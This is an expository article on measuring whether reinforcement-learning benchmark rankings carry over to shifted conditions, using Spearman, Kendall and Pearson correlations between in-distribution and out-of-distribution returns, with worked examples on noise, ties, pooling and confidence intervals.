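# Rank correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution returns as a test of reinforcement-learning benchmarks

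## What the correlation measures and how it is read

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives a numerical reward, and learns by trial and error to collect more of it. Researchers compare these programs on benchmarks, which are standard tasks with standard scoring, and they mostly score the programs under the same conditions they trained in. Real robots and traffic controllers meet other conditions. To test whether a benchmark ranking holds under different conditions, a researcher can train many programs, score each one under both the training conditions and altered ones, and compute the rank correlation between the two lists of scores. The correlation ranges from −1, when one list reverses the order of the other, to 1, when both lists put the programs in the same order.

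### Agents, returns and shifts

In a simulated walking task, a two-legged figure has to move forward without falling over. The program that controls its joints is the agent. The environment is everything the agent interacts with, which here means the body, the ground, gravity, and the rule that determines the reward. Many times a second, the agent receives an observation (joint angles, speeds), picks an action (how hard to turn each joint), and gets back a reward and a new observation. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick actions from observations. Training changes the policy, which is then held fixed during testing.

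Return is the total reward an agent collects in an episode, averaged over many episodes. For the walker, an episode runs from a starting pose until the figure falls or time runs out. Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested this kind of walker, and they write the return of a policy π as

η_Θ(π) = E[R]

where R is the reward accumulated over an episode, E is the average over episodes, and Θ stands for the settings of the environment, such as body mass, friction, gravity and wind. If the settings themselves vary from episode to episode, following some distribution p(Θ), the return is the average of η_Θ(π) over that distribution. There is one wrinkle. Most algorithms maximise a discounted sum, in which a reward counts for less the later it comes, while benchmark scores usually add up the raw rewards. Castro (2025),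 in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, points out that these are different objectives.

The training distribution is the p(Θ) used to generate the training episodes. It can be very narrow, with one body mass, one floor and a little randomness in the starting pose. In-distribution (ID) return is the return an agent earns in environments from that distribution, whether or not it trained on them. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard protocol for Procgen, a suite of video games with computer-generated levels, as training on 200 levels of a game and then testing on the full range. The same generator makes both sets of levels, so a score on the unseen ones is still an ID return.

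A shift is a specified change between training and test, such as making the walker's body heavier. Out-of-distribution (OOD) return is the return of the same agent under the shift, without retraining. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) sorts shifts by the part of the interaction that changes: the starting state, what the agent observes, how its policy turns into actions, the physics of the environment (as with a heavier body), or the reward rule. Across published benchmarks and the paper's own small experiments, the ranking of methods varied with the part that changed, so a walker that copes with extra weight may still fail with noisy sensors.

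Shifts also vary in strength, so any correlation between ID and OOD return applies only to a particular shift at a particular strength. Fujimoto, Suetterlein and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance*, describe three hypothetical agents under a steadily worsening shift. All three have the same return averaged over the whole run, but one starts highest and finishes lowest, apparently because it overfitted to the training environment, and another never declines. Ranking the agents early in the run would give a different order from ranking them late.

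The correlation also depends on the agent population, which is the set of trained agents that supply the pairs of scores. Zhao and colleagues computed it across seven variants of a single training algorithm. Träuble, Dittadi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of RL Agents*, trained 11,520 policies for a robot finger. The policies differed in random seed, in the pretrained network that processed the camera image, and in whether training penalised large weights. The correlation informs different choices depending on how the agents differ. Among agents that differ only in random seed, it bears on whether to keep the highest-scoring training run, and among agents from different algorithms, it bears on which algorithm to adopt.

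### Why benchmarks rank by training return

The Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of around 60 Atari games, has been a standard benchmark for over a decade. Castro describes how researchers use it. They express each score relative to a human player's, aggregate the scores over games and random seeds, and rank the algorithms by the result. Ideally they would tune an algorithm on some games and evaluate it on others, but Castro observes that this has become less common and that papers now tend to present results on a single set of games. Kirk and colleagues had already criticized Atari and MuJoCo, the physics simulator behind the walker, for testing an agent in exactly the environment it trained in.

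Agents have often been tested in the same settings they trained in, partly because, as Zhao and colleagues note, getting an agent to solve its training task at all was for a long time the difficult part. A separate test matters less when most agents fail the training. But this practice assumes that the settings in use match those in training, which Zhao and colleagues write as Θ_train = Θ_test, or more generally as identical distributions of settings. They allow that this can hold for Atari, where the game is the same in training and testing. It cannot hold for a physical robot trained in simulation, because no simulator reproduces the robot's body and surroundings exactly.

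Choosing agents by benchmark score only requires that agents keep the same order out of distribution (OOD) as in distribution (ID). For example, someone choosing between two walking controllers needs the one that does better in simulation to also do better on a heavier body. Both may do much worse on that body, and the choice will still be right if their order stays the same. The rank correlation between ID and OOD return directly tests whether the order holds.

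The ranking of algorithms can change even without a distribution shift. Castro compared DQN and Rainbow, two well-known game-playing algorithms, on different subsets of the Atari games and found that their ranking could change dramatically with the subset. Castro also found that a small setting, when an episode ends, had a large effect on performance. Some popular software libraries end an episode whenever the player loses a life, while others continue until the game is over, so two laboratories can report ID returns for the same game but be using different environments.

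### Three coefficients

Write xᵢ for the ID return of agent i, yᵢ for its OOD return, x̄ and ȳ for the averages over the population, and n for the number of agents. Pearson's r is

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √( Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)² )

It works on the returns themselves. Spearman's rho is the same formula applied to ranks: the agent with the highest ID return gets ID rank 1, the next gets 2, and likewise for OOD return. If no two agents tie, it simplifies to

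rho = 1 − 6 Σdᵢ² / ( n(n² − 1) )

where dᵢ is the difference between agent i's two ranks. Kendall's tau compares the agents two at a time. A pair is concordant if the same agent is ahead on both scores and discordant if the lead changes hands. With C concordant and D discordant pairs,

tau = (C − D) / ( n(n − 1)/2 )

and the denominator is simply the number of pairs. (Ties need a correction in both rank coefficients, and they are common when many agents reach the maximum score.)

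All three coefficients range from −1 to 1, but they reach those limits under different conditions. De Winter, Gosling and Potter (2016), in *Comparing the Pearson and Spearman Correlation Coefficients Across Distributions and Sample Sizes*, explain that r is high when the points lie close to a straight line, while rho is high when the two scores have a similar order. They recommend rho when the data have heavy tails or outliers. Returns often do, because a walker that falls immediately scores very differently from one that stays up.

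### Six agents by hand

Suppose six walkers, A to F, earn the following returns, first with the normal body and then with the heavier one.

| Agent | ID return | ID rank | OOD return | OOD rank | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 1 | 30 | 5 | −4 | 16 |
| B | 90 | 2 | 55 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 85 | 3 | 50 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 70 | 4 | 45 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 60 | 5 | 35 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| F | 40 | 6 | 20 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

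The squared differences add up to 20, so rho = 1 − (6 × 20)/(6 × 35) = 1 − 120/210 = 0.43.

Tau is calculated from the 15 possible pairs of walkers. A beats B, C, D and E in training but loses to each of them with the heavier body, which makes four discordant pairs. The other 11 are concordant, so tau = (11 − 4)/15 = 0.47. Tau is the easier of the two coefficients to interpret. If two of these walkers are picked at random, there is an 11 in 15 chance, or 73%, that the one with the higher ID return also has the higher OOD return.

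All the disagreement comes from A, the benchmark winner. Rho squares the rank differences, so A's fall of four places contributes 16 of the total of 20, which puts rho slightly below tau here. Tau is usually smaller than rho. For normally distributed scores, the formulas in de Winter and colleagues show that a Pearson correlation of 0.80 corresponds to a rho of 0.79 and a tau of 0.59. A tau of 0.59 in one paper therefore does not necessarily indicate a weaker relation than a rho of 0.79 in another. There is also no exact conversion between the two. By the bounds in Xu, Hou and colleagues (2010), *Comparison of Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau*, a tau of 0.47 in a very large population is compatible with any rho from 0.20 to 0.86.

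Pearson's r for the six walkers is 0.63. If heavy penalties for falling lowered F's OOD return with the heavier body from 20 to −400, F would still rank last, so rho and tau would not change. But r would rise to 0.79, because F's point would be so far from the others that it would largely determine the fitted line. The training ranking would be no better as a guide to which walker to choose, which is a good reason not to use r for a question about order, or at least never to report it alone.

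### High, near zero, negative

A value near 1 means that the ID ranking carries over to the shift in question, so the best walker in training is also the best, or nearly the best, with the heavier body. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), a study of ordinary supervised learning, concludes that where the correlation holds, improving ID performance also improves OOD performance. But if the two rankings agree, the shifted test adds little to the ranking that training scores already gave, and a researcher who built the test to pick out robust agents has some reason to wonder whether it does.

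Values near zero are the hardest to interpret. ID return may carry no information about which agents do well after the shift. The measurement may also be poor, either because there are too few test episodes or because the agents' returns are so close that noise determines their order. Or there may be a clear pattern that a single coefficient cannot express. If F is removed from the table, rho for the remaining five walkers is exactly 0 (tau is 0.2), although B, C, D and E are still in perfect order and only A is out of place. If A is removed instead of F, both coefficients are 1. Six agents are too few for anything except illustration, but the same problem can occur in larger populations. A scatter plot of the two returns will usually show which explanation applies.

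A negative value means that agents with higher training returns tend to do worse after the shift. Zhao and colleagues found mostly negative correlations on their simulated robots and concluded that selecting by training return would often pick the least robust method. The natural explanation is overfitting. A walker can gain the last few points of training return with a gait that depends on its exact body mass, and that gait then fails when the mass changes.

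The correlation alone does not prove such a trade-off, because it compares different agents, which may differ in more than how thoroughly they fitted the training environment. Using a smaller network, for instance, could lower ID return and raise OOD return for other reasons. The explanation matters less to someone choosing an agent, because a strongly negative correlation means that the agents ranked highest on the benchmark tend to have the lowest OOD returns.

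### Order, loss and adequacy

Rho and tau depend only on the order of the returns, not on their level. Suppose every walker loses 90% of its return with the heavier body. A goes from 95 to 9.5, B from 90 to 9, and so on down to F, which goes from 40 to 4. None of them can really walk any more, but rho and tau are both 1. Xu and colleagues list this as a general property of both coefficients, which equal 1 whenever one score is any increasing function of the other.

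The reverse case is just as easy to build. If six walkers have ID returns of 95, 94, 93, 92, 91 and 90 and OOD returns, in the same order, of 89, 90, 91, 92, 93 and 94, rho is −1, its lowest possible value. Yet no walker loses more than six points, so any of them would be a satisfactory choice.

People who ask whether agents are "robust" may have any of three questions in mind:

- Does the order carry over?
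- How much return do the agents lose?
- Is any agent good enough?

Rank correlation measures only agreement in order, averaged over the whole population, but a benchmark's user often wants just the top entry. In the table, a rho of 0.43 suggests moderate agreement, yet a user who picks the top entry by ID return gets A, whose OOD return is 30, while B's is 55.

Loss is measured as a difference or a ratio. The usual measure is the generalisation gap, which is ID return minus OOD return. On average the six walkers drop from 73 to 39, a gap of 34 points or 47%. The gap is a poor way to choose among agents, though. Kirk and colleagues point out that a model which performs at chance in both training and testing has a gap of 0, and they recommend using the gap only alongside test performance. In the table, F has the smallest gap, 20 points, but is the worst walker on both bodies. D loses the smallest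 percentage of its return, 36%, but B and C still earn more than D after the shift.

Whether any agent is good enough depends on a standard from outside the data. If a walker needs a return of 60 to cross a room, none of the six qualifies with the heavier body. If 50 is enough, B and C qualify, but A, the benchmark winner, does not. The correlation is 0.43 under either standard. *Accuracy on the Line* recommends that papers report both ID and OOD performance for any technique they propose. Doing the same here would let readers compute the correlation, the losses and the number of agents above any threshold, whereas they cannot recover the returns from the correlation alone.

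## Estimating the correlation: noise, ties and the choice of agents

Computing rho from the agents' ID and OOD returns takes one line of code, but how much the result means depends on the choice of agents and shifts, and on the number of episodes and training runs.

### Choosing the agents

A researcher must first decide what counts as one agent. In *Measured or Real?*, a study of noisy measurements taken from trained models, Li and Ni (2026) advise naming the unit and the replicates before any analysis. The units are the things being compared, and a replicate is one instance of the randomness to average over. If the unit is a single trained policy, the replicates are episodes, and if it is an algorithm, they are training runs, each with its own episodes. Five training runs of each of 10 algorithms therefore give 50 points for the correlation if the unit is a policy, but only 10 if it is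 an algorithm.

The agents also need to differ enough in ID return, because a correlation weakens when they differ little on one of the scores. Statisticians call this range restriction. Removing F, the worst of the six walkers on both bodies, lowered rho from 0.43 to 0. Conversely, adding one weak agent can create a correlation where there was none. A population that includes an untrained policy or a few failed runs will usually show a positive rho, because a walker that cannot stand does badly on any body. That correlation does not help someone choose among walkers that work.

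For Pearson's r the size of the effect is easy to calculate, provided that OOD return rises linearly with ID return and the scatter around the line is constant. If the correlation in the full population is r, and a subset has an ID standard deviation u times as large, the correlation in the subset is

r_subset = u·r / √(1 − r² + u²r²)

If r = 0.8 across all agents, it falls to 0.55 in a subset with half the spread of in-distribution returns and to 0.32 in one with a quarter of the spread, even though the line relating the two returns stays the same. On a mature benchmark, where nearly every published agent scores close to the maximum, the correlation can therefore be low among the leading agents but high across all agents ever trained.

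The correlation should be computed over the agents that the benchmark's users will choose between. If they will only consider agents that solve the training task, it should cover only those agents. The researcher has to base the cut-off on ID return and set it in advance, since dropping agents after seeing their OOD returns can produce almost any result. Reporting the spread of ID returns next to rho requires no extra runs and lets readers judge how much the range was restricted.

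### Fixing the shifts

A simulator lets researchers test many shifts, such as heavier bodies, slippery floors and noisy sensors, each at any strength. With 10 agents and no relation between the two returns, rho falls outside ±0.65 about one time in 20. A researcher who tries 20 unrelated shifts therefore has a 64% chance of seeing at least one value that extreme. Researchers can address this by writing down the shifts, their strengths and the choice of coefficient before scoring any agent, and then reporting every result.

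Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, also state in advance what results would count against their position. They argue that leaderboard rankings of language-model agents do not carry over to new conditions, and name three kinds of shift on which to test this. One requirement for their position to stand is a rho below 0.85 on at least two of the three. They have committed to publishing the position as refuted if the results do not meet their requirements.

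Each shift needs its own correlation, because averaging OOD returns over shifts before ranking can hide a reversal in rank between them. Li and Ni give an example with two language models, Qwen2-1.5B and Llama-3.2-3B, on a set of science questions. Qwen2 trailed by 3.8 percentage points when the prompt contained no solved examples and led by 16.6 when it contained two. Averaged over the two settings, Qwen2 leads by 6.4 points, which is the wrong ranking for prompts without examples.

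### Running enough episodes

An agent's return over a finite number of episodes is its true mean return plus noise. If the noise in the two scores is independent, it leaves their covariance unchanged on average but adds to the variance of each. The variances are in the denominator of Pearson's r, so the observed correlation shrinks towards zero. This is attenuation, and its size follows from the reliability of each score, which is the share of the variance between agents that comes from true differences:

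R = τ² / (τ² + σ²/K)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the agents' true returns, σ is the standard deviation of one agent's return from episode to episode, and K is the number of episodes per agent. Then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(R_ID × R_OOD)

Suppose that the walkers' true returns have a standard deviation of 10 points under both conditions, that a single walker's return varies by 30 points from episode to episode, and that the true correlation is 0.8.

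| Episodes per agent, each condition | Reliability of each score | Expected correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.79 |

With 10 episodes, a strong relation looks moderate. Measuring one score much more precisely than the other also wastes episodes. In this example, 100 episodes in training conditions and 10 under the shift give an expected correlation of 0.56, while splitting the same total evenly, with 55 of each, gives 0.69.

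Range restriction makes the noise problem worse. If the agents' true returns differ by only 5 points instead of 10, the reliability with 10 episodes drops from 0.53 to 0.22, and each agent needs four times as many episodes to bring it back to 0.53. So no fixed number of episodes is always enough. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, scored each training run on Atari games by its average over 100 episodes, which would be plenty for agents that differ widely but too few for nearly equal ones.

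The formula assumes independent noise, which is easy to violate by accident. If the simulator uses the same random seeds under both conditions, a walker that copes well with those starting poses scores higher in both, and the correlation comes out too high. Li and Ni found a similar problem in image classification, where the errors in two scores from the same training run correlated at 0.28. In their simulations, an error correlation of 0.3 raised the estimate by 0.15. Using different seeds for the ID and OOD episodes removes this source of correlated errors.

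### Estimating reliability from split episodes

Nobody knows τ and σ in advance, but the episodes themselves contain the information. Take each agent's ID episodes, split them at random into two halves, average each half, and correlate the two sets of averages across agents. The result, r, is the reliability of a score based on half the episodes. The Spearman–Brown formula converts it to the full number:

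R = 2r / (1 + r)

If the halves correlate at 0.6, the full score has a reliability of 0.75. The result of a single split depends on chance, so it is better to repeat the split many times. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) used 1,000 random splits of its human respondents to find how closely any prediction could match their rankings. It also cautions that the Spearman–Brown and attenuation formulas are only approximate for rank correlations.

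The same steps give a reliability for the OOD returns. If it is 0.60, the highest correlation we could expect from these data is √(0.75 × 0.60) = 0.67, even if the true rankings agreed perfectly. An observed correlation of 0.5 should therefore be compared with 0.67 rather than 1.

The ceiling is most useful when the observed correlation is near zero, where it helps to tell a missing relation from a poor measurement. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) found almost no correlation between language models in which questions they answer differently when irrelevant text precedes them. On one benchmark, noise alone could not explain the near-zero values, because the attenuation factor was at least 0.75 and a true correlation of 0.30 would still have appeared as 0.22 or more.

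Dividing the observed correlation by the ceiling to estimate the true correlation works badly when the reliabilities are low or uncertain. In a simulation with a true correlation of 0.80, *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations* obtained corrected values from 0.38 to 1.72. Li and Ni applied the correction to two measures of how difficult a training image is, separately for each of 100 image classes, and got correlations outside the range −1 to 1 for 70 of them. The largest was about 24,000, because the estimated reliabilities were almost zero.

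Even a correction that gives a sensible value needs a wider interval than the usual one. Moss (2026), in *Inference for Disattenuated Correlations*, works through a case with 100 subjects, an observed correlation of 0.6 and two reliabilities of 0.5. The standard method treats the reliabilities as known and gives an interval from 0.95 to 1. Once the uncertainty in the reliabilities is included, the interval starts at 0.84. (The corrected value itself would be 1.2, which is impossible, so both intervals stop at 1.)

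Li and Ni recommend correcting only if both reliabilities are clearly above zero, and even then dividing by the upper end of each reliability's confidence interval. In simulations with 500 units, this more than halved the squared error. With 50 units and reliabilities of 0.2, their rule left the correlation uncorrected 87% of the time. Populations of trained agents are often no larger than 50. Simulated episodes usually take little compute compared with training, so running more of them is generally better than correcting for having run too few.

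### Variation between training runs

Evaluating a policy over more episodes does not remove the variation between training runs. Training the same algorithm with a different random seed produces a different policy, whose true return may be much higher or lower. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured this variation by running two common algorithms, PPO and SAC, 100 times on each of 59 simulated control tasks. Runs of the same algorithm on the same task differed only in their seed.

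On a task where a walker has to stand up, PPO's returns ranged from about 200 to 900 out of a possible 1,000. On a task where the agent has to swing a pendulum upright, about 30% of PPO runs failed. Tanaka and Mahmood measure this variation by the gap between the 5th and 95th percentile runs, as a percentage of the possible range of returns. Over the last 100,000 training steps, the gap averaged 33% for PPO and 25% for SAC across 21 tasks on which all the algorithms could make progress. Two newer algorithms that plan with a learned model of the environment varied less, with gaps of 17% for TD-MPC2 and 11% for TD-MPC.

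They also criticise the habit of reporting only a standard error, which shrinks as the number of runs grows and so does not show how much the runs differ. A standard deviation can mislead too. In the pendulum task, a band of one standard deviation around the mean included none of the failed runs.

This variation between runs is noise if the units being ranked are algorithms, but it reflects real differences between agents if each trained policy is a unit. Suppose that the algorithms' true averages have a standard deviation of 10 points, as before, and that runs of the same algorithm have a standard deviation of 20. With five runs per algorithm, the reliability of the algorithms' scores cannot exceed 100/(100 + 400/5) = 0.56, even with unlimited episodes. With 25 runs, the limit is 0.86.

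Few experiments have had that many runs. Agarwal and colleagues found in 2021 that experiments usually used 3 to 10, while their analysis of a benchmark of 26 Atari games suggested that it takes 50 to 100 runs to estimate an algorithm's median score precisely.

A version of the shared-seed problem also affects comparisons between algorithms. If one of an algorithm's five runs fails, that run lowers both its ID and its OOD average, which accounts for part of the agreement between the two. Computing the ID average from some of the runs and the OOD average from the others fixes this, because the errors in the two averages are then no longer correlated. Each average is noisier, however, so this method requires more runs.

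### Ranking agents that tie

In the competition that Patel and colleagues describe, 20 teams in the planning track had only eight distinct public scores, so many tied. For Spearman's rho, tied agents each get the average of the places they occupy, so four agents tied at the top each get rank 2.5. With ties, the shortcut formula that uses squared rank differences is no longer exact.

For Kendall's tau there are several ways of handling ties. With P = n(n − 1)/2 pairs in all, of which T_ID tie on ID return and T_OOD tie on OOD return, the most widely used version is

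tau-b = (C − D) / √( (P − T_ID)(P − T_OOD) )

Goodman and Kruskal's gamma ignores every pair with a tie and equals (C − D)/(C + D). The choice of coefficient can greatly affect the result. Suppose six walkers have ID returns of 100, 100, 100, 100, 80 and 60 and OOD returns, in the same order, of 90, 70, 50, 30, 20 and 10. Of the 15 pairs, six tie on ID return and the other nine are concordant. Plain tau is 9/15 = 0.60, tau-b is 9/√(9 × 15) = 0.77, rho is 0.85 and gamma is 1.

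Pohle, Wermuth and Weiß (2025), in *Asymptotic Inference for Rank Correlations*, favour gamma on general grounds, because the other coefficients can fall short of 1 under perfect dependence when there are ties. But gamma leaves out tied pairs, which is a drawback when judging a benchmark. Four walkers share the top ID score, yet their OOD returns run from 30 to 90, so the ID score gives a user no help with the most important choice, which of the four to pick. Tau-b is the safer default, and should be reported with the number of agents at the maximum.

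### Attaching an interval

A correlation from a handful of agents could easily have come out differently with another handful. The standard interval for rho uses Fisher's transformation, which stretches the scale near −1 and 1, where estimates bunch up against the limit:

z = ½ ln( (1 + rho) / (1 − rho) )

Bonett and Wright (2000), in *Sample Size Requirements for Estimating Pearson, Kendall and Spearman Correlations*, give its standard error as

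SE = √( (1 + rho²/2) / (n − 3) )

The 95% interval runs from z − 1.96·SE to z + 1.96·SE, and the inverse transformation, tanh, converts both ends back to the correlation scale. The results for an observed rho of 0.6 follow.

| Agents | 95% interval for rho |
|---|---|
| 10 | −0.11 to 0.90 |
| 20 | 0.17 to 0.84 |
| 50 | 0.36 to 0.76 |
| 200 | 0.49 to 0.69 |

A rank correlation computed from ten agents is too imprecise to distinguish a useless benchmark from an excellent one. Patel and colleagues had this problem in the execution track of the same competition, where the public and hidden rankings of 13 teams had a rho of −0.13. The interval ran from about −0.64 to 0.45, and they treat the result as no more than suggestive, though the negative sign could reflect overfitting to the public test.

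Bonett and Wright also tabulate how many agents a study needs for a confidence interval of a given width. For a rho around 0.6, a total width of 0.2 requires 189 agents and a width of 0.3 requires 86. A tau of 0.6 requires only 73 agents for a width of 0.2, but it indicates about as strong a relation as a rho of 0.8, which requires 72.

Bonett and Wright tested the formula on samples of 20 to 200, so the row for 10 agents is an extrapolation. They also assumed that there are no ties and that the two scores are jointly normal after some rescaling of each. Pohle and colleagues point to evidence that approximations of this type can be inaccurate. They derive intervals that remain valid with ties and provide software to compute them.

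A bootstrap makes fewer assumptions. It draws n agents at random from the population with replacement, recomputes the correlation, repeats this thousands of times, and takes the middle 95% of the results. *CrossMean* (2026), a paper on combining several trained networks into one, does this for every rank correlation it reports. One of these is a rho of −0.72 over 25 sets of tasks. Its bootstrap interval is −0.91 to −0.40, and Bonett and Wright's formula gives −0.88 to −0.41, so the choice of method hardly matters here. Bootstrap intervals are less reliable for small samples with many ties. *The Assessment of Performance of Correlation Estimates in Discrete Bivariate Distributions* (2015) tested several kinds of bootstrap on count data, and the intervals for rho approached 95% coverage only with samples of about 50 or more.

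### Several tasks

Researchers who have only a few agents per task may pool all the tasks into one calculation, which can reverse the sign of the correlation. Suppose three agents train on an easy task and three on a hard one.

| Task | ID returns | OOD returns | rho within the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100, 90, 80 | 60, 70, 80 | −1 |
| Hard | 30, 20, 10 | 0, 10, 20 | −1 |
| Pooled | all six | all six | +0.54 |

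On each task, the agent with the best ID return has the worst OOD return. The pooled correlation is positive only because every agent on the easy task gets higher returns than every agent on the hard task, both ID and OOD. This correlation does not help anyone choose an agent, because people choose among agents for the same task.

Tu, Li and Shepherd (2024), in *Between- and Within-Cluster Spearman Rank Correlations*, show how the two parts combine. If b is the share of the variation in the pooled ranks that lies between task averages, then approximately

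rho_pooled = rho_between·√(b_ID·b_OOD) + rho_within·√((1 − b_ID)(1 − b_OOD))

In the example, b is 0.77 for both scores, rho_between is 1 and rho_within is −1, so the pooled correlation is 0.77 − 0.23 = 0.54. The more the tasks differ in difficulty, the less the ranking within tasks contributes to the pooled correlation.

Pooling can inflate correlations in real data too. *What Do Digital Traces Predict?* (2026) tried to predict ratings of students' work from the web pages the students had consulted. For one rating, predictions and outcomes correlated at 0.415 when pooled over tasks and at 0.015 within tasks. The predictions reflected which task a student was doing, but almost nothing about how well the student did it. When the study standardised the ratings within each task, the median gap between pooled and within-task correlations fell from 0.169 to 0.008.

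The simplest safe procedure is to compute rho separately for each task, report all the values, and then average them. An average alone could hide a mixture of strongly positive and strongly negative tasks. *Planned Test-Time Scaling with Coordinated Reasoning Paths* (2026) uses a different method for problems that each supply only a few points. It sorts the points within each problem by the first score, averages both scores over problems at each position, and correlates the averages. This removes differences in difficulty between problems, but it also averages away most of the scatter, so the correlation can be close to 1 even if the relation within a typical problem is weak.

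A high average within-task correlation also supports only some decisions. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (2026), a mathematical study of choosing policies with an imperfect evaluator, proves that a high average limits the loss from picking the best-scoring policy separately for each task. It gives no such guarantee for picking one policy to use on all tasks. Suppose policy A earns 1 on the first task and 0 on all the others, while policy B earns slightly less than 1 on the first and 1 on all the others. If the benchmark orders the policies perfectly on every task but its scores for the first task are on a far larger scale, A can have the higher average score. The user would then choose A, although B is better overall and every within-task correlation is 1.

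Pooling over algorithms raises the same issue as pooling over tasks. With 20 runs each of five algorithms, a correlation over all 100 agents combines differences between algorithms with differences between runs of the same algorithm. Tu and colleagues recommend looking at the total, between-group and within-group correlations together. Here the between-group correlation is relevant to choosing which algorithm to adopt, and the within-group correlation to choosing which run to keep.

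### Agents that share a component

The interval formula assumes that agents are independent. Often they are not, for instance when many policies use the same pretrained encoder to process camera images, as in the robot-finger experiments. Suppose a researcher trains 20 policies on each of 10 encoders and finds a rho of 0.6. For 200 agents, the formula gives an interval from 0.49 to 0.69. But if the encoder determines most of a policy's return both in and out of distribution, the data contain little more than 10 independent observations, and the interval should be closer to the one for 10 agents, which runs from −0.11 to 0.90.

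A grouped bootstrap deals with this by drawing whole encoders instead of single policies. All 20 of an encoder's policies enter the calculation each time the encoder is drawn. The same procedure works for any shared component, such as a training dataset or starting checkpoint. If the agents share two components that cut across each other, such as an encoder and a dataset, it is sensible to resample by each separately and report the wider interval.

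The stratified bootstrap that Agarwal and colleagues recommend for benchmark scores keeps the set of tasks fixed and resamples the runs within each task, so its interval shows how much the result could vary with new runs on the same tasks. Readers of a benchmark usually want to know how much the result could vary with new tasks or new encoders, which requires resampling whole tasks or whole encoders.

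Neither procedure can make up for having very few groups. Agarwal and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals were too narrow with only three runs. Intervals based on three encoders would also be too narrow, however many policies a researcher trained on each.

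## Image classifiers: where the reasoning was worked out

Much of the reasoning about whether scores carry over to new conditions comes from image classification. A classifier assigns a label to each picture, and its accuracy is the share it labels correctly. The in-distribution test uses new pictures from the same source as the training set, and the out-of-distribution test uses pictures from a different source, such as another hospital or a later year.

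Older theory offered only a bound on the difference between ID and OOD accuracy, and that bound widens as the two sources of pictures become less alike. It allows two models with equal ID accuracy to differ widely after a shift. But in the experiments in *Accuracy on the Line*, OOD accuracy on most of the shifts was lower than ID accuracy and almost completely predictable from it.

### Accuracy on the line

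The experiments covered more than 3,000 trained models, from old methods such as nearest neighbours and random forests to convolutional networks and vision transformers. Some shifted test sets came from carefully repeating the original data collection, and some came from other benchmarks with the same labels. Others had artificial corruptions such as fog, or reflected real changes in time and place.

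| Training pictures | Shifted test | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photos, ten classes) | CIFAR-10.2, a new collection | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, another benchmark | 0.991 | 949 |
| CIFAR-10 | Added fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| CIFAR-10 | Changed brightness | 0.940 | 519 |
| ImageNet (web photos) | ImageNet-V2, a new collection | 0.996 | 219 |
| FMoW (satellite images) | Later years, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
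| iWildCam (wildlife cameras) | New cameras, pretrained models | 0.881 | 66 |
| iWildCam | New cameras, models trained from scratch | 0.536 | 63 |

R² is the square of Pearson's r, computed here after probit scaling. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so a straight line through raw accuracies can only hold over a limited range. The probit function, Φ⁻¹, removes the limit by converting an accuracy p into the point on the standard normal curve that has a share p of the area to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1, 97.7% becomes 2 and 99.9% becomes about 3. The trend is then

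Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = a·Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + b

with a slope a and an intercept b that depend on the shift. Probit scaling never changes the order of two models, so rho and tau are the same with or without it.

Changing a model's settings, stopping its training early or giving it as little as 1% of the training data moved it along the line but not off it. The populations therefore included some very weak models, which strengthens the correlation. By the range-restriction formula, a line with an R² of 0.995 would give a correlation of 0.82 in a subset with a tenth of the spread in probit-scaled ID accuracy. With the R² of 0.940 found for brightness, the correlation would be only 0.37. So ID accuracy can predict the OOD ranking of even fairly similar models when the line is as tight as the best of these, but may not when the line only looks nearly as good on a plot.

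The trend did not hold on some shifts. In Camelyon17, the classifier has to detect tumours in tissue images, and the OOD images come from a hospital absent from the training set. Among models with 95% ID accuracy, OOD accuracy ranged from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95%. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the variation. Adding random noise to the CIFAR-10 images also gave a weak trend, with an R² of 0.44.

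### Effective robustness

If a new training method raises OOD accuracy, it may only have moved the model up the line, as any improvement in ID accuracy would. Effective robustness subtracts that part:

effective robustness = OOD accuracy − Φ( a·Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + b )

Φ turns the predicted probit value back into an accuracy. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) fitted a line with slope 0.842 and intercept −0.216 to CIFAR-10 models tested on CIFAR-10.1, another new collection of the same kind of photos. For example, suppose a hypothetical model P has an ID accuracy of 90%. The probit of 0.90 is 1.28, the line gives 0.842 × 1.28 − 0.216 = 0.86, and Φ(0.86) is about 80.6%. If P gets 84% on the shifted test, its effective robustness is 3.4 points. The table adds two more hypothetical models.

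| Model | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | Predicted by the line | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90.0% | 84.0% | 80.6% | +3.4 |
| Q | 95.0% | 87.0% | 87.9% | −0.9 |
| R | 52.5% | 48.9% | 43.5% | +5.4 |

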